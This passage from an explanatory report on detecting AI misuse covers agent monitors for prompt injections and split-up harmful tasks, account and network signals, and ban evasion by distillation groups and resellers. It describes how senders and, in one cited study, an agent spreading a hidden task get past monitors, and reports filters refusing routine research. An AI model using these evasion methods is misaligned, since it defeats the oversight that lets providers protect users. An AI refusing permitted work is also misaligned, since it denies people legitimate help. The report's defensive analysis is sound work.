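| Content, whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Action, whole conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Action, current message only | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The content monitor did little better than guessing on injections because every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent ignores it. At best, it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. The action monitor caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues also modified a different content monitor to judge the agent's latest action. Its AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma, and from 0.62 to 0.99 with another model, Qwen3.6.

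Whether the content monitor's flags are mistakes depends on the provider's aim. If the agent ignores a malicious instruction, the provider has no reason to stop the agent or suspect the user. But a provider trying to find out who is planting such instructions would want to know about the attempt.

None of these figures measures how well a monitor resists manipulation. Pramod and colleagues warn that good performance on the benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional breaches of a security policy, but does not show whether it can withstand an intentional adversary. The transcripts existed before the monitors judged them, and no sender changed anything in response to a verdict. The AUC of 0.99 therefore measures informativeness before senders respond, like the first table in the example with three signals. A malicious sender cannot remove the harmful action, but might get the agent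 to describe it in harmless terms or break it into smaller steps. The benchmark does not show how much either change would help the sender.

With a false-positive limit of 2% instead of 10%, five of the six combinations of monitor and task in the table had no usable threshold. The monitors gave the highest scores to so many harmless transcripts that even the highest threshold would have flagged more than 2% of them.

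Misuse detection needs to monitor an agent's answers as well as its actions. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal, so someone who read only the text would have thought the agent had declined. One model, Mistral-7B, rarely fetched the web page, but gave a harmful answer in 64.5% of the cases where it did not. A monitor that watched only for tool calls would have missed those answers.

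### Tasks split into innocent parts

One of the benchmark's split-up tasks begins with a request to find a company's employee website. The user then asks the agent to write an email to staff about security, create a new email account, send the email and save the replies. Each request could be normal office work, but together they are an attempt to steal passwords, which later requests use to steal financial information.

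A monitor that judges each message separately cannot use evidence from earlier messages. A *stateful* monitor carries information forward, so weak evidence can accumulate. Suppose each of six requests is three times as common in harmful tasks as in harmless ones. A likelihood ratio of 3 is far too low to justify a flag, but if the six requests were independent, the combined ratio would be 3⁶, or 729. The real ratio would be lower because steps in honest projects also tend to occur together. For example, someone who drafts a security notice will probably want to send it.

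The split-up tasks that Pramod and colleagues used come from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which found that monitors did better when they also saw the earlier requests. Pramod and colleagues confirmed this on longer transcripts that include the agent's actions. For all nine models they compared, a monitor that read the whole conversation had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than one that saw only the current message.

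A sender can try to hide the connection between harmful requests by adding unrelated ones between them. This takes little effort, and Chen, Joshi and colleagues found that it made harmful tasks harder to recognise. In Pramod and colleagues' test, about half of the gaps between harmful requests contained a harmless one. This lowered every Gemma monitor's detection rate for harmful tasks, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points. Random padding therefore seems to offer little protection from a monitor that reads everything, although a sender who chose the extra requests carefully might do better.

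A monitor that keeps state by rereading the whole conversation after each message needs much more compute as the conversation grows. If all messages are the same length, it processes the equivalent of 55 messages instead of 10 in a ten-message conversation, and 5,050 instead of 100 in a 100-message conversation. Using a smaller model reduces the compute needed, and even a model with 2 billion parameters had an AUC of at least 0.90 on split-up tasks. On injections, however, the action monitor's AUC fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one.

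Giving a monitor more history does not always help by itself. Pramod and colleagues cite *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control* (Hills, Caspary and Stickland, 2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a software project. Monitors that were simply given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it. The adversary in that study was the agent, but a user who spreads a task over a long conversation creates the same problem.

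A stateful monitor also needs access to all the parts of a task. If one agent divides a task among several others, a monitor that watches each of them separately can't connect the parts, just as a monitor with no memory can't. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the agent that hands out the work, because its transcript contains every part. If a user spreads the parts over several accounts, no single transcript contains them all.

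### Flagging harm in time

A monitor may flag a split-up task too late to stop it, or so early that it interrupts harmless work. To judge the timing, Pramod and colleagues define a *harm window*, which runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action to when it takes the action that achieves the overall goal. In the password example, which has 72 messages numbered from 0, the agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen financial information to the attacker at message 68. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late.

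The timing score is the share of harmful transcripts in which the monitor's first flag falls inside the window, again with fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts flagged. The Gemma action monitor scored 0.95 on injections. Timing scores were much lower on split-up tasks, even though the same monitors detected over 90% of the harmful transcripts.

| Gemma monitor | Detection rate, split-up tasks | Timing score, split-up tasks |
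|---|---|---|
| Content, whole conversation | 96% | 0.17 |
| Action, whole conversation | 94% | 0.43 |
| Extract and evaluate | 93% | 0.50 |

The extract-and-evaluate monitor uses one call to a language model to pick out suspicious quotations and a second call, which doesn't include the full conversation, to score them. Its timing score of 0.50 was the highest of any Gemma monitor, but it is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. With a threshold set in advance, the score fell to 0.38. The first flag came early in 52% of the harmful transcripts and late in only 2%, and the monitor missed 8% entirely.

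Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for someone's login details, which their definition does not count as harm. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label had marked the start of harm too late, and only one was a clear mistake by the monitor. If flags up to four messages before the window also count, the best score rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and with sixteen messages it rises to 0.86. The timing scores are therefore low mostly because it is hard to say where preparation ends and harm begins.

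The content monitor's score is low partly because it often flags the user's harmful request. That request comes one message before the agent commits to acting on it, and the window starts only with the agent's message. Counting only the monitor's flags on the agent's messages raises its score from 0.17 to 0.41.

Flagging a request before the agent responds can be a mistake if the agent is about to refuse. Pramod and colleagues tested this with copies of the harmful transcripts that end in a refusal at the first harmful step. Most action monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, while content monitors that read the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% with nearly every model. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor that decides whether to stop an agent. But a provider looking for malicious accounts would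 want to keep the flag as evidence, because the user was trying to do harm.

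## Signals about accounts, identities and networks

A flag on an account is useful only while the user keeps that account. A banned user can try to open another, which starts with no flags or history. Providers therefore also look at who is sending the requests, where they come from and who pays for them. Checking these signals can connect a new account to an old one, or at least make the new one harder to set up.

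### What a sender has to replace after a ban

| Signal | What it can reveal | How a malicious sender fakes it | Does a ban bring the cost back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Whether the user may have arrived recently or returned after a ban | Wait, or buy or steal an old account | Yes, unless other accounts are already ageing |
| Payment | Who pays, and which accounts have the same payer | Use a virtual or stolen card | Yes, for each new card |
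| Location | Whether the user is in a country the provider does not serve | Route traffic through another country | Hardly, since one service can supply many addresses |
| Verified identity | Who opened the account | Forge, steal or rent an identity | Yes, if the provider remembers identities it has banned |
| Usage history | What the user has worked on, and how | Spread the work over several accounts or add ordinary requests | Only if the provider requires a history |
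| Shared infrastructure | Which accounts may have the same operator | Use separate devices, addresses and cards | Yes, and it grows with the number of accounts |
| Links to known offenders | Whether a banned user has returned | Replace everything that connects the accounts | The cost begins with the first ban |

A recurring cost deters more when the provider finds and bans replacement accounts quickly. If a replacement account costs c and lasts L days, the sender pays c/L for each day of access. At $40 per account, access costs $20 a day if the provider bans each account after 2 days, but $1 a day if the ban takes 40 days. An operation that earns $5 a day from each account could make a profit with the slower bans but not with the faster ones.

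A banned user who returns must also avoid reusing anything the provider has on record. Suppose the provider has recorded five identifiers, such as a card and a device, and the user has a 10% chance of forgetting to replace any given one. The chance of forgetting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An organised group would probably make fewer mistakes. Honest people share cards with relatives and networks with colleagues, so a single match often justifies only a closer look.

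### How senders hid their accounts in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how senders altered account, identity and network signals. The company selected its most notable and novel cases, so they do not show how common each method is.

The largest operations collected Claude's answers to train other models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic attributes them to Chinese AI companies, which it does not allow to use Claude. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Having spare accounts limited the delay from the ban but did not make each account cheaper.

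Dividing the reported traffic by the number of accounts shows how differently the operations behaved:

| Company named by Anthropic | Accounts | Reported traffic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in 10 days | About 280 |
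| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day | About 860 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout and sent an equal share of the traffic. Even so, a limit on each account's traffic would have little effect on an operation like Moonshot's, whose average account sent no more requests than a light honest user might. But distillation requires many answers in total, so sending less from each account means using more accounts. At six exchanges per account, Alibaba would have needed about half a million accounts on its busiest day. A traffic limit can therefore make other signals more valuable, because the sender has to keep many more accounts looking unrelated.

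Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. It also notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and that Google published a threat tracker on the subject in 2026.

Attackers who steal API keys don't need to build a convincing account, because they inherit the age, payment record and identity of the owner's account. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. Another group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Banning the account would have cut off the victim, and the attacker could have continued with another key.

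The other signals can be bought too. Anthropic (2025) lists cases involving synthetic identity services and an AI-powered store for stolen payment cards.

### A reseller that returned within days

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for potentially dangerous virus research. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide where its users were. It also used a service with *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not keep the content of conversations. The platform's developers used resellers and fake accounts for their own work.

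Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform under new identities through ordinary consumer subscriptions. Meanwhile, its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. Later material made the research sound less dangerous.

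The ban forced the operator to replace its accounts and identities, but doing so took too little time or money to keep it out. Anthropic still connected the later activity to the earlier case despite the new identities. Recognising a returning user is therefore easier than excluding one, at least when the user's business keeps the same customers and software.

Resellers also make an account's history harder to interpret. In another case, a newly created account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer's work involved research on dangerous viruses, but a detector that summarised the whole account would have mixed it with the other customers' work. The account's logins came through proxies also used by a banned group of accounts, so the shared infrastructure was easier to interpret than the usage history.

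### What 832 banned accounts show

Usage history is more informative when an account has one operator. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account had done and matches it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, producing 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

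They also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat the user posed, including intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Another 35 were for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and 30 were for the actual or potential impact.

A user's technical skill and the number of techniques they used were weak guides to risk. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation in scores. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so errors in those grades could have weakened the correlation between skill and the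 score.

The strongest single marker of risk was lateral movement, moving from one machine to another inside a network the attacker has already entered. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of the difference may come from how the score is calculated, since work inside a victim's network probably earns more points for impact.

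One espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute its danger to its *scaffolding*, the code and tools that let the model carry out a series of steps with little human input. The model scanned networks, broke into them and chose what to examine next, while people set the targets and made a few important decisions. Any one prompt might have resembled a request from a much less dangerous user, but the sequence of steps showed that the model was running most of the operation.

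In its summary, Anthropic calls scaffolding a "more durable differentiator" than techniques, because more users are starting to use AI inside victims' networks. But scaffolding may not stay distinctive for long either. Three months later, Anthropic reported that publicly available software reproduces much of it and that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted it. Legitimate security companies also build agents that scan and test networks automatically. Scaffolding therefore seems better evidence of how much an account could do than of whether its owner is malicious.

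The study includes no honest accounts, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for any of these signals. It also covers only accounts that Anthropic detected, banned and understood in enough detail to classify. If accounts that used lateral movement were half as likely as others to end up in the study, for example, their true share among malicious accounts would be about 12% instead of 6.5%. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

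### Judging an account by its neighbours

A provider can also judge an account by the accounts around it, as Facebook does on a very large scale with Deep Entity Classification (DEC). For example, users decide how many friend requests they send, but they have little control over how many their friends send (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Entity Classification*).

DEC starts with the people, groups, posts, devices and internet addresses connected to an account, then usually follows their connections too. It summarises their properties with averages, percentiles and similar statistics, such as the average age of a user's friends' accounts. This gives more than 20,000 features. To limit computation, DEC uses at most 50 neighbours for each feature and picks a new random sample each time it checks the account.

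DEC leaves out the account's own properties. In an earlier experiment, a spam detector relied so heavily on whether users posted links that it flagged almost everyone who did. Spammers could also avoid that signal by putting the link in an image.

Training has two stages because reliable labels are expensive. A neural network first learns from over 30 million rough labels, which come from user reports, simple rules and known attacks. It reduces thousands of features to 32 numbers. A second model then learns from 240,000 accounts labelled by human reviewers and uses the 32 numbers to produce a score.

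Xu and colleagues tested DEC on accounts that had already passed several other checks. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Detector | AUC | Abusive accounts caught at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Account's own behaviour | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Neighbours, one training stage | 0.89 | 22% |
| Neighbours, both training stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The second training stage hardly changed the AUC but more than doubled the number of abusive accounts caught at 95% precision. However, half of the test accounts were abusive. If Xu and colleagues calculated precision on that mixture, catching 50% of abusive accounts at 95% precision means flagging about 2.6% of honest ones. In a population of a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, the same rates would produce 50 correct flags and about 26,000 false ones. An AI provider would need a much stricter threshold or further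 checks.

Facebook's results in deployment were better. Over one month, at least 97% of DEC's flags were correct. Xu and colleagues estimate that DEC reduced the share of active accounts that were abusive by 27%, to 3.8% from the 5.2% expected without it. Attackers had adapted to some earlier detectors within hours, but Facebook had no reports of this after introducing DEC.

This is better evidence of robustness than Yang and colleagues' test on Twitter, because attackers could respond to DEC while Facebook was using it. Reviewers also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, so widespread evasion should have appeared in the figures unless it fooled the reviewers too. But the study covered only one month, and Facebook's own researchers carried it out.

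An attacker could create a group of fake accounts and connect them to one another. Xu and colleagues argue that a group isolated from real users would look suspicious, while links to real users would bring in features the attacker doesn't control. An attacker could also try to get an honest user flagged by sending them friend requests from abusive accounts. Xu and colleagues' system, Deep Entity Classification (DEC), ignores requests the user hasn't accepted, and one bad connection is not enough to cause a false positive.

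### What carries over to AI services

An AI service has no friendship graph, and its users do not need one. A spammer on Facebook has to send friend requests to real people, some of whom will reject them, but a person who uses an AI model to plan a break-in can work alone.

The other kinds of connection are more useful. AI accounts can share a device, payment card, internet address or employer, or work on the same files. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* describes how a detector for the payment service Alipay connects accounts to the devices they use. The detector relies on attackers' tendency to run many accounts from a few devices and to use those accounts at similar times. A group of AI accounts run by a reseller could show both patterns.

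Attackers can pay to remove these connections. Suppose an internet address costs $5 a month and an operator uses it for 50 accounts, or $0.10 per account. If the provider starts investigating any address with more than five unrelated accounts, the operator has to spend $1 per account to stay within the limit. The signal still raises the cost of running many accounts, but it no longer identifies them. This is weaker protection than DEC's, because an attacker can buy another address more easily than they can change how thousands of real people behave.

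Shared connections also reveal little about someone with a single account. DEC has the same weakness with accounts that have few connections. Xu and colleagues consider these accounts less harmful because they reach fewer people, but that reasoning does not hold for AI models. Anthropic reports that one subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards.

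Hijacked accounts are a separate problem because their older connections were made by an honest user. *SocialWatch*, by Huang, Xie and colleagues, looks for hijacked accounts through patterns of communication between users. An AI provider has less such information and would have to rely more on changes in an account's devices, locations or tasks.

### Verified access as a costly signal

OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity features to users with verified access. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company rates Astra as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

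OpenAI gives users different levels of access depending on how much it knows about them. Fortune (2026) reports that only a small group of testers has Astra's full cyber capabilities, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) describes a version for approved business users in the Daybreak programme, and a planned version with additional restrictions for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders.

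OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of the programme, could require applicants to describe their organisation, its security expertise and their planned defensive work. As in the earlier documentation example, a real security team can answer these questions more easily than an impostor, but an impostor can still make up part of the intended use with little effort.

Verification is probably the hardest account signal to replace after a ban. A person has only one genuine identity, and a company that loses its approval cannot easily become a different company with an established record. But attackers value the most powerful capabilities most, so they have more reason to buy a convincing identity or break into an approved organisation to reach them. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to get access to an unreleased Claude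 model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the case shows that restricting a model makes the people who have access to it a target.

The same criminal could also defeat identity checks on other online services. In one scheme, victims completed a genuine check through a fake website while the criminal took over the verified session. The check correctly confirmed that a real person was present, but someone else then used the account. Renting an identity has a similar effect, since the named person passes the check and lets another person send the requests. Checking identity again before particularly sensitive work would make both methods harder, because the attacker would need the real person's cooperation or another successful deception.

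A rule based only on a user's institution would exclude many honest people. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

Honest users lose access for other reasons too. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, but also how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. On that last criterion, a trustworthy student or independent researcher may have less to offer than a company that protects a power grid. People without accepted documents or an established employer may find it hard to apply at all.

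Identity checks also create a privacy risk, especially for people who need to work anonymously. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, attackers stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. A provider that collects identity documents has to protect them from similar theft, because stolen documents could make it easier to impersonate honest people elsewhere.

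### When the provider keeps no records

Zero data retention protects confidential material, such as a hospital's patient records or a law firm's documents, but it also removes evidence of misuse. A classifier can still check a request while the model is answering it, as Anthropic's did in the reseller case. But the provider can't reread the conversation later, compare it with other sessions or test whether a new detector would have flagged it.

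A task is much harder to recognise when a user spreads it over several days. The provider may still know which account sent the requests and when, but the account and timing would not show what the requests had in common.

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that providers need both evidence about users and some retained data to offer advanced capabilities safely. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may further restrict some cyber capabilities when it cannot see how customers use them, including under zero data retention. Customers with ordinary needs can then keep their privacy, but those who want the riskiest capabilities may have to accept some monitoring.

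A provider could also keep limited information, such as a classifier's score and a broad topic for each request, and delete the text. Repeated high scores would still accumulate on the account, but an investigator could not check whether they came from a malicious project or from a toxicologist's normal work.

### What sharing between companies would add

A malicious user can split work across providers as well as accounts. When Claude would refuse a request, the reseller's platform sent it to another company's model. The operator of a network of deceptive dating apps used Claude for most conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to create images. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from one of Anthropic's better-protected models. Zhipu then moved to an older Claude model and another company's system because,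 according to Anthropic, it considered their safeguards weaker. A provider that looked only at its own records would have mistaken this move for a success.

Bans could become more expensive to evade if companies shared signals about banned identities. Suppose a false identity costs $50 and works at five companies. Without sharing, a ban at one company leaves the identity usable at the other four. If all five recognise it after the first ban, the banned user has to buy another identity to continue at any of them.

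Shared signals can also help a company notice a weak pattern. If two companies independently flag an account, and each flag has a likelihood ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 100. But if the second company flagged the account only because the first had warned it, the combined ratio is still 10. Companies would need to record where each suspicion came from. Otherwise, one false positive could look as if several companies had confirmed it, and an honest user could be shut out of all of them.

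Bianco's pyramid suggests that shared internet addresses will go out of date much sooner than descriptions of how an operation works. Identity records could reveal a returning person more reliably than either, but sharing them creates greater privacy risks and makes mistakes more serious.

Anthropic shares findings with other AI companies, and did so after it banned the research platform's accounts. The operator still returned to Claude within days. Sharing can help companies recognise the same operation sooner, but they also need a way to stop it from getting new accounts.

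## Choosing thresholds and responses when honest users are affected

After collecting signals about a request and the account behind it, a provider must decide how to combine them, how high a score must be before it acts, and what action to take. These decisions also affect honest users, who far outnumber malicious ones.

### Combining cheap and costly signals

A signal that senders can easily fake can still work as a first filter to select requests for closer review. Suppose a classifier that reads wording sends 95% of malicious requests to a slower check, which catches 90% of them. Together they catch about 86%. If malicious users change their wording so that the filter sends only 40%, the two together catch at most 40%, however good the slower check is. The provider can reduce this risk by also sending the slower check a random sample of other requests, along with every request from accounts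 that show a signal that is harder to fake, such as a link to banned infrastructure.

Filters that refuse requests outright can prevent a better check from running. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on biology tasks. Agents that examined the biological data sometimes recognised threats that had passed more superficial filters, but the providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the point of examining the data. The safeguards missed many concealed threats while refusing a significant share of routine research.

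A provider can also combine a signal that is easy to fake with other signals, for example by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In the earlier example with three signals, 20% of malicious accounts and 90% of honest ones stated a purpose, so stating one had a ratio of 0.22. A link to banned infrastructure had a ratio of 40. If the signals are independent, an account with both has a combined ratio of about 9. But once every malicious user states a purpose, the ratio for doing so rises to about 1.1. If the provider kept using the old figure, users could reduce the ratio from their other signals by more than three quarters by stating a purpose.

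It is safer to let a signal that is easy to manipulate raise suspicion but never lower it. This means, however, that honest users get no credit for a true explanation. Such a signal should also lead only to a closer look, because once malicious users learn to avoid it, most of the people who still show it will be honest. A signal that is hard to fake, such as confirmed employment at a security company, can reasonably lower suspicion, though attackers sometimes take over genuine accounts.

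### Detectors that miss the same requests

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches requests that the first one misses. Suppose each detector misses 20% of malicious requests, and the provider acts if either one flags a request. If m is each detector's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

m² + ρm(1 − m)

of malicious requests.

| Correlation between misses | Requests that both miss | Improvement over one detector |
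|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 points |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | None |

If two detectors each flag 1% of honest requests and their false positives are independent, a system that flags a request when either detector does will flag about 2% of honest requests, however much their misses overlap. If both miss the same misuse, adding the second detector roughly doubles the number of honest requests flagged and catches no more misuse.

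Manipulation can create this correlation. Suppose both detectors rely on wording, and a disguise that gets past one also gets past the other. If the disguise raises each detector's miss rate to 60%, the pair also misses 60%. If the second detector uses links between accounts instead, its miss rate stays at 20%, and the pair misses only 12% as long as the misses are independent. Two text classifiers may appear independent on ordinary requests but fail together on disguised ones, so the provider should measure how often both miss the same disguised request. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) says that some developers and outside researchers have begun estimating the risk that remains when several safeguards work together.

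### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on the harm of a miss, H, and the cost of a false alarm, F. If an account has a probability p of being malicious, acting on it is worthwhile when

p/(1 − p) > F/H.

If H is $10,000 and F is $20, the odds of misuse only have to exceed 1 to 500. A provider can therefore have good reason to examine an account whose user is almost certainly honest, as long as the examination does little harm.

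Suppose a provider scores a million accounts each month, 100 of which are malicious. The table shows the total harm from misses and false alarms at each threshold.

| Flag scores of at least | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Total cost, false alarm costs $20 | Total cost, false alarm costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 100 | $602,000 | $620,000 |
| 8 | 60 | 500 | $410,000 | $500,000 |
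| 7 | 75 | 2,000 | $290,000 | $650,000 |
| 6 | 85 | 10,000 | $350,000 | $2,150,000 |

The best threshold is 7 if a false alarm costs $20, but 8 if it costs $200. A provider therefore has to decide how it will respond to a flag before choosing a threshold. It may need a low threshold for extra monitoring and a much higher one for a ban.

Review capacity can also change the decision. If reviewers can examine only 1,000 accounts a month, a threshold of 7 flags more than they can review, at 2,075. Reviewing 1,000 of these at random would find about 36 malicious accounts, whereas reviewing every account that scores at least 8 would find 60 and leave time for 440 more reviews. Reviewers should therefore start with the highest scores. About one in 101 accounts scoring between 7 and 8 is malicious, so finding each malicious account in that range costs about $2,000 in false alarms. Since a miss costs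 $10,000, the provider should hire more reviewers if they cost less than $8,000 per malicious account found.

Nobody can reliably put a dollar value on some harms, such as help with a weapon, but a provider can still work out what value its threshold implies. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6 catches 10 more malicious accounts and causes 8,000 more false alarms, which cost $160,000 at $20 each. A provider that keeps the threshold at 7 is treating each of those 10 missed accounts as causing less than $16,000 of harm on average.

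The same threshold will rarely suit every service. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that an assistant open to everyone and a platform for verified life scientists should meet different standards. Verified scientists are less likely to be malicious, and wrongly refusing them may delay valuable research. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers assess safeguards separately for each major version of a service, and add other oversight if they relax restrictions for vetted researchers.

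### Choosing a response

| Response | When it limits harm | Can the provider undo a mistake? | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an answer | Before the user sees it | Yes, by answering later | One answer and some time |
| Limit capabilities | As soon as the limit applies | Yes, but not the delay | Some kinds of work |
| Ask for verification | Before further access | Partly, since the user has already shared documents | Time and privacy, or access if they have no accepted documents |
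| Review silently | After a reviewer reads the case | Mostly, since the user's access hasn't changed | Privacy |
| Ban the account | Before the account's next request | Yes, on appeal, but not the interruption | All access, including for unrelated work |

A fast response matters most when a single answer could cause serious harm. When misuse takes weeks, the provider has time to review the case and avoid interrupting honest users.

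The probability of misuse also affects the choice. Suppose three responses have the following effects:

| Response | Harm prevented if the user is malicious | Cost if the user is honest | Best when the probability of misuse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent review | $3,000 | $10 | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| Verification | $6,000 | $50 | 1.3% to 32% |
| Ban | $8,000 | $1,000 | Above 32% |

A ban is better than doing nothing once the probability reaches 11%, but verification is better than a ban until the probability reaches 32%. Without a moderate option such as verification, the provider would have to ban people on weaker evidence or let more misuse continue.

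*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that increases its response in steps. Classifiers block and record harmful requests and answers. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and if they continue, to a warning and then a ban. A person reviews the most serious incidents and reports the user to the authorities. The paper mentions human review only at that last stage, so an honest toxicologist could apparently lose an account before anyone had read the requests. A provider could reduce this risk by having someone review each case before a ban. The paper does not test its sequence against alternatives.

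### The burden on honest users

A detector can impose costs on honest users even if it eventually gives them the right verdict. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* defines *social burden* as the average cost that a deserving person would have to pay to get a favourable verdict:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | deserving ],

where the minimum is over every x′ that the rule f accepts. The measure counts this cost even if the person decides not to pay it.

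In the earlier cut-off example, accounts with a true score of 50 or more were malicious, avoiding a flag was worth $10, and lowering the score cost $2 per point. Suppose 9,999 honest accounts are spread evenly between 45 and 50, and 20 malicious ones are spread evenly between 50 and 55.

| Cut-off | Malicious accounts that escape | Honest accounts that need to change | Total burden on honest users |
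|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| 47.5 | 10 | About 5,000 | About $12,500 |
| 45 | 0 | 9,999 | About $50,000 |

Moving the threshold halfway catches half of the accounts that would otherwise escape and imposes a quarter of the burden, because fewer honest users need to change and each needs to change less. Since the most accurate rule imposes the greatest burden, the paper argues that the right balance will often lie between that rule and the best rule for people who don't manipulate.

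The paper also suggests tightening a rule gradually, since people need time to learn how to manipulate it. An institution may sometimes do better to ignore a signal altogether. The paper gives the example of a university that drops a standardised test because it costs applicants hundreds of dollars and barely improves admissions decisions.

Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, include this burden in their measure of error. They count an error whenever a deserving person has to manipulate to get a favourable verdict, or an undeserving person can get one by manipulating. In the example, a cut-off of 45 produces 9,999 errors by this measure and a cut-off of 50 produces 20. The measure gives every error the same weight, so a provider that considers a miss much worse than a burden on an honest user would have to adjust it.

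### When some people pay more to change

The burden may also fall unequally. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study a decision-maker who must apply the same rule to two groups, although manipulation is more expensive for one of them. Suppose the true boundary is still 50, and lowering a suspicion score costs group A $2 per point and group B $5. With $10 at stake, people in group A will lower their scores by less than 5 points and people in group B by less than 2.

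| Cut-off | Malicious users in group A who escape | Honest users in group B who stay flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | None | Scores from 47 to just under 50 |
| 46 | Scores from 50 to just under 51 | Scores from 48 to just under 50 |
| 48 | Scores from 50 to just under 53 | None |

No cut-off classifies both groups correctly. Hu and colleagues prove that any reasonable rule in their model errs only by wrongly accepting people who can easily change their features and wrongly rejecting people who find it harder. This happens even when the decision-maker knows how hard such changes are for each group. In misuse detection, group A might be employees whose company helps them document their work, and group B might be independent researchers.

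Helping the disadvantaged group can leave honest users worse off. Suppose a provider avoids false alarms above all else and sets the cut-off at 48. It then halves group B's cost to $2.50 per point. Group B users can now lower their scores by almost 4 points, so the provider can lower the cut-off to 46 and catch more malicious users in group A without leaving any honest user flagged. But honest users in both groups with scores between 46 and 50 now pay more. For example, a group B user with a score of 49 used to pay $5 to get below 48 and now pays $7.50 to get below 46. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can make both groups worse off while only the decision-maker gains. A provider that helps applicants with documentation should be careful about raising its requirements afterwards.

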